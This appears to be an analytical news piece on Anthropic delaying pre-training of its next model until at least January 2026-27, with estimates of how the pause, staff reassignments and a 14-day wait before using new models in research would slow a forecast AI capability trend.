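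Anthropic's latest delay was still in force in early December. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January to improve safety and security (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said no incident had prompted the decision. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

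A six-week pause barely changes a forecast for several years ahead. If every developer stopped all progress for six weeks and then returned to a four-month doubling time, the horizon on any later date would be about 21% shorter than on the old trend. But if growth in training compute fell from 5-fold to 2-fold a year, the horizon after two years would be only a quarter of its trend value if efficiency gains are independent, and about a tenth if they are proportional. Anthropic's delay should shorten the horizon by less than 21%, because its research continues and its rivals are still training.

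Other parts of Anthropic's plan could last longer. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. This leaves fewer people to look for better algorithms, and those who moved may not return when pre-training resumes. UNN also reports that Anthropic recently suspended the general release of new frontier models, which would hold back public coding tools even if the company's internal models kept improving.

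Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. If it trained such a model every four months, its researchers would rely on the previous one for about a ninth of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which UNN says Amodei has recommended, would raise that share to between half and three-quarters. Amodei describes the 14 days as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait.
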